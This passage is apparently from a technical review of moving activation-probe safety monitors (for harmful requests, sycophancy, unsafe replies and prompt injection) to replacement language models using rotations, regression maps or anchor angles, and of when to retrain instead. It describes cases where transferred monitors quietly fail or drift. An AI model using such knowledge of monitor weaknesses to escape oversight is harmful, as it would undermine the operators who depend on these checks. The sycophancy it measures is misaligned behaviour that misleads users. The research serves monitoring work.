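Sometimes the replacement model comes from another developer, has a different number of dimensions and shares no weights with the old one. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested whether a rotation could still transfer a probe between such models. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which gave 30 ordered pairs. To align each pair, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both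 models.

Their main method is orthogonal Procrustes. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations of sentence i in the old and new models, after subtracting each model's average. The method looks for the matrix R that minimizes Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖² without changing lengths or angles. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ as U S Vᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains only scaling factors. Dropping the scaling factors gives

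R = U Vᵀ

The probe's direction in the new model is then R w. With 600 sentences, the map covers at most 599 dimensions, and any part of w outside them is lost. For difference-of-means probes, Alpman and Altun estimated this loss at 10% to 30% of the agreement between the two models' directions.

On four tasks that depend only on the input, the transferred difference-of-means probes kept most of the native probes' advantage over chance. Across all 30 pairs, their median AUROC was 0.98 for harmful requests from a dialogue dataset, 0.97 for XSTest, 0.81 for true statements, and 0.77 for telling hard mathematics problems from easy ones.

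### Why difference-of-means probes transfer better

Logistic regression did worse than the difference of means on most tasks. To find out why, Alpman and Altun used a formula that moves gradually from one kind of probe to another:

w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ + γ·(tr Σ / d)·I

Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, tr Σ / d is the average variance per dimension, and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1, every direction counts as equally variable, so w is the difference of means. As γ approaches 0, w approaches the corrected direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which gives extra weight to directions along which activations vary little. Logistic regression with weak regularization does something similar.

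Suppose the class means differ by 2 in a coordinate with variance 4, and by 0.1 in a coordinate with variance 0.04. The difference-of-means weights are (2, 0.1), while the corrected weights are (0.5, 2.5). On the original model, the corrected probe has a slightly higher AUROC, 0.79 compared with 0.76. Now suppose the map between models replaces the second coordinate with noise of variance 1. The corrected probe's AUROC falls to 0.60 because it relies heavily on that coordinate, while the difference-of-means probe's AUROC stays at 0.76.

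The table shows the results for 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models. The last column is for logistic regression with regularization chosen by cross-validation on the old model.

| Task | Native, γ = 0.001 | Transferred, γ = 0.001 | Native, difference of means | Transferred, difference of means | Transferred, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
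| XSTest | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| True statements | 0.853 | 0.602 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Hard mathematics | 0.736 | 0.608 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

Other measurements support this explanation. Directions with high variance within a class matched much better between models than directions with low variance. The low-variance directions were also poorly estimated. When Alpman and Altun trained two probes on separate halves of the same data, the cosine between them was only 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3, but 0.78 to 0.97 for the difference of means.

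The probe that is most accurate on the old model may therefore not transfer best. On true statements, moving from γ = 0.9 to the difference of means lowered native AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised transferred AUROC from 0.81 to 0.82. More training data could also hurt transfer. At γ = 0.1, using 300 training examples instead of 30 raised native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62, as the probe learned directions specific to the old model. This trade-off appeared clearly only for true statements. On the other three tasks, the difference of means also had the highest native AUROC, or tied for it, among the values of γ compared.

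Simple probes did not always have the advantage. When Alpman and Altun trained probes on one prompt-injection dataset and tested them on another, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the simpler difference of means.

### Why maps that fit better transfer worse

Maps more flexible than a rotation predicted the old model's activations more accurately but gave worse probes. The table shows results with 20,000 SQuAD sentences, averaged over the four tasks. The first column of numbers is the cosine between predicted and actual activations on new sentences, and the last is the cosine between the transferred probe's direction and the new model's own difference of means.

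| Map | Fit to activations | Probe AUROC | Agreement with native direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 0.76 | 0.877 | 0.13 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Nonlinear (kernel) ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.852 | 0.07 |

Alpman and Altun attribute this to the objective used to fit the maps. Regression minimizes the total error on activations from SQuAD sentences, and 97% of the variance in those activations lies in a quarter of the directions. Fitting the other directions well barely lowers the total error, so ridge regression shrinks them towards zero. It multiplied components in the top quarter by about 0.88 and those in the bottom quarter by about 0.12. If a probe weights one direction of each kind equally, this shrinkage alone turns it by 37°. A rotation preserves lengths,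 so it can't shrink any direction.

A direction that hardly varies in encyclopedia text may vary a lot between easy and hard mathematics problems. About 40% of the squared length of the native mathematics probe lay outside SQuAD's top quarter. Shrinking directions that vary little in the alignment text can therefore hurt, even though difference-of-means probes benefit from giving less weight to directions that vary little within the classes they separate.

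Distorted directions may not fully explain the failure, because directional agreement predicts performance poorly here too. On the mathematics task, the rotated and native probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, yet the rotated probe kept about 95% of the native probe's advantage over chance.

Dingeto's results seem to point the other way, since rotation recovered only half of the loss and a more flexible map recovered the rest. The alignment data probably accounts for much of the difference. Dingeto's models read only stories built from fixed templates, so a map fitted to such stories would cover the directions the probes needed. Alpman and Altun fitted their maps to general text and used them on quite different tasks. When they fitted the maps to unlabelled sentences from the task's own domain instead, the AUROC for true statements rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Fitting them to a mixture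 of prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages raised the difference-of-means result on the second prompt-injection dataset from 0.78 to 0.89.

### When the label depends on the model

Rotation worked less well for sycophancy, where the probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Native logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for transferred ones. With difference-of-means probes, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 after transfer.

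This loss could arise either because the map failed to carry the direction across or because the two models give in to different prompts, which would make the old labels wrong for the new model. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun also tested each probe on the old model's activations with the new model's labels. This test doesn't use the map, so the map can't explain any drop in it.

For the difference-of-means probe, label disagreement between the two models explained about 31% of the average loss over all 300 test prompts, and errors in the map explained the rest. On prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' original answers, the models behaved the same way only 70% of the time, and disagreement explained 98% of the loss. A perfect map would hardly have helped on these prompts, because the probe had learned which prompts sway the old model.

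The same problem could arise when a developer fine-tunes a single model. If refusal training changes which requests the model refuses, realignment might restore a refusal probe's old predictions without making them correct for the fine-tuned model. This problem did not affect Duan's monitors because all four predicted a label of the prompt, which stays the same when the model changes.

### Replacing coordinates with distances

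Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. For an activation h(x) and k anchor prompts, the input to their anchored probes is a list of k angles:

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))], where s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

If one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's, these angles are the same in both. Adding a constant vector to every activation, or stretching the space unevenly, changes them. The list always has k entries, so the models can have different widths. Joining the activations from all layers, as Bakker and Louizos usually do, also removes the need to match layers between models.

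To move a probe to a new model, one runs the anchor prompts through that model and applies the frozen probe to the new angles, without needing activations from the old model. When several old models were available, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that transferred best among them, without using labels from the new model.

| What the probe predicts | Native anchored probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
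| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, SciQ | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether the model's mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The first three rows use questions with two possible answers. The last three rows depend on the model's own behaviour, as sycophancy did, but the probes transferred better. Different models may tend to struggle with the same mathematics problems and give unsafe replies to the same prompts. A probe that recognizes such prompts would then transfer even if it detected nothing specific to the model.

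Some probes failed when transferred to a new model even though the information was still present there. On TruthfulQA, probes from every other model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while a native probe, trained on that model itself, did well. On mathematics solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, transferred probes scored 0.52 and native probes about 0.79. An operator without labels from the new model would not have detected either failure.

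The rotation argument also doesn't explain why anchored probes held up after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mainly rotated the activations, recomputing the anchors with the updated model should cancel the rotation. Bakker and Louizos tried this, but it did not improve the all-layer probes overall. After LoRA training on 512 examples, their 3B model's probe lost 0.036 with the original anchor activations and 0.065 with recomputed ones. Recomputing helped the single-layer probes on the 7B model, but they still lost more than the all-layer probes.

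Alpman and Altun compared rotation and anchor angles directly, using the same 600 SQuAD sentences as alignment data for rotation and as anchors for the other method. With difference-of-means probes, the median AUROC over their four tasks was 0.88 for rotation and 0.71 for anchor angles. With logistic regression, it was 0.82 and 0.71. General text may put the anchor method at a disadvantage, because Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the task's own training data. Anchor angles also required activations from every layer and about 148 megabytes of stored anchors, while the rotated probe was a single vector of about 7 kilobytes.

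### Repair or retrain?

Retraining the probe takes little computation if the operator still has the labelled prompts. With 1,000 of them, it takes 1,000 runs of the new model and a short calculation. Realignment with 7,000 pairs needs no labels, but it takes 7,000 runs of the new model, plus 7,000 of the old one unless the operator saved its activations. One map works for every probe at the same layer and token position, so realignment becomes more attractive when an operator has many monitors.

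Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. They see transfer as a temporary solution for when the texts have been deleted, can't be shared for privacy reasons, or belong to another company. They calculated that a native probe needs at most 4 labelled examples from the new model to match a transferred difference-of-means probe on XSTest, 19 on harmful requests, 21 on true statements and 57 on hard mathematics. Combining a few labels with the transferred direction did clearly better than either alone on only one of the four tasks.

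Retraining a probe takes more work when its labels depend on the model's behaviour, because someone has to collect and label responses from the new model. In these cases, a transferred probe is also most likely to predict the old model's behaviour.

With either method, the threshold needs to be reset for new data. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest's safe prompts. The transferred probes flagged 31% of them and the native probes 27%. When they set the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts instead, both kinds of probe flagged about 5% of the other half. At that setting, the transferred probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and the native ones 86%. Measuring that recall also required labelled unsafe prompts, and an operator with a few dozen prompts of each kind can often train a native probe that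 does just as well as a transferred one.
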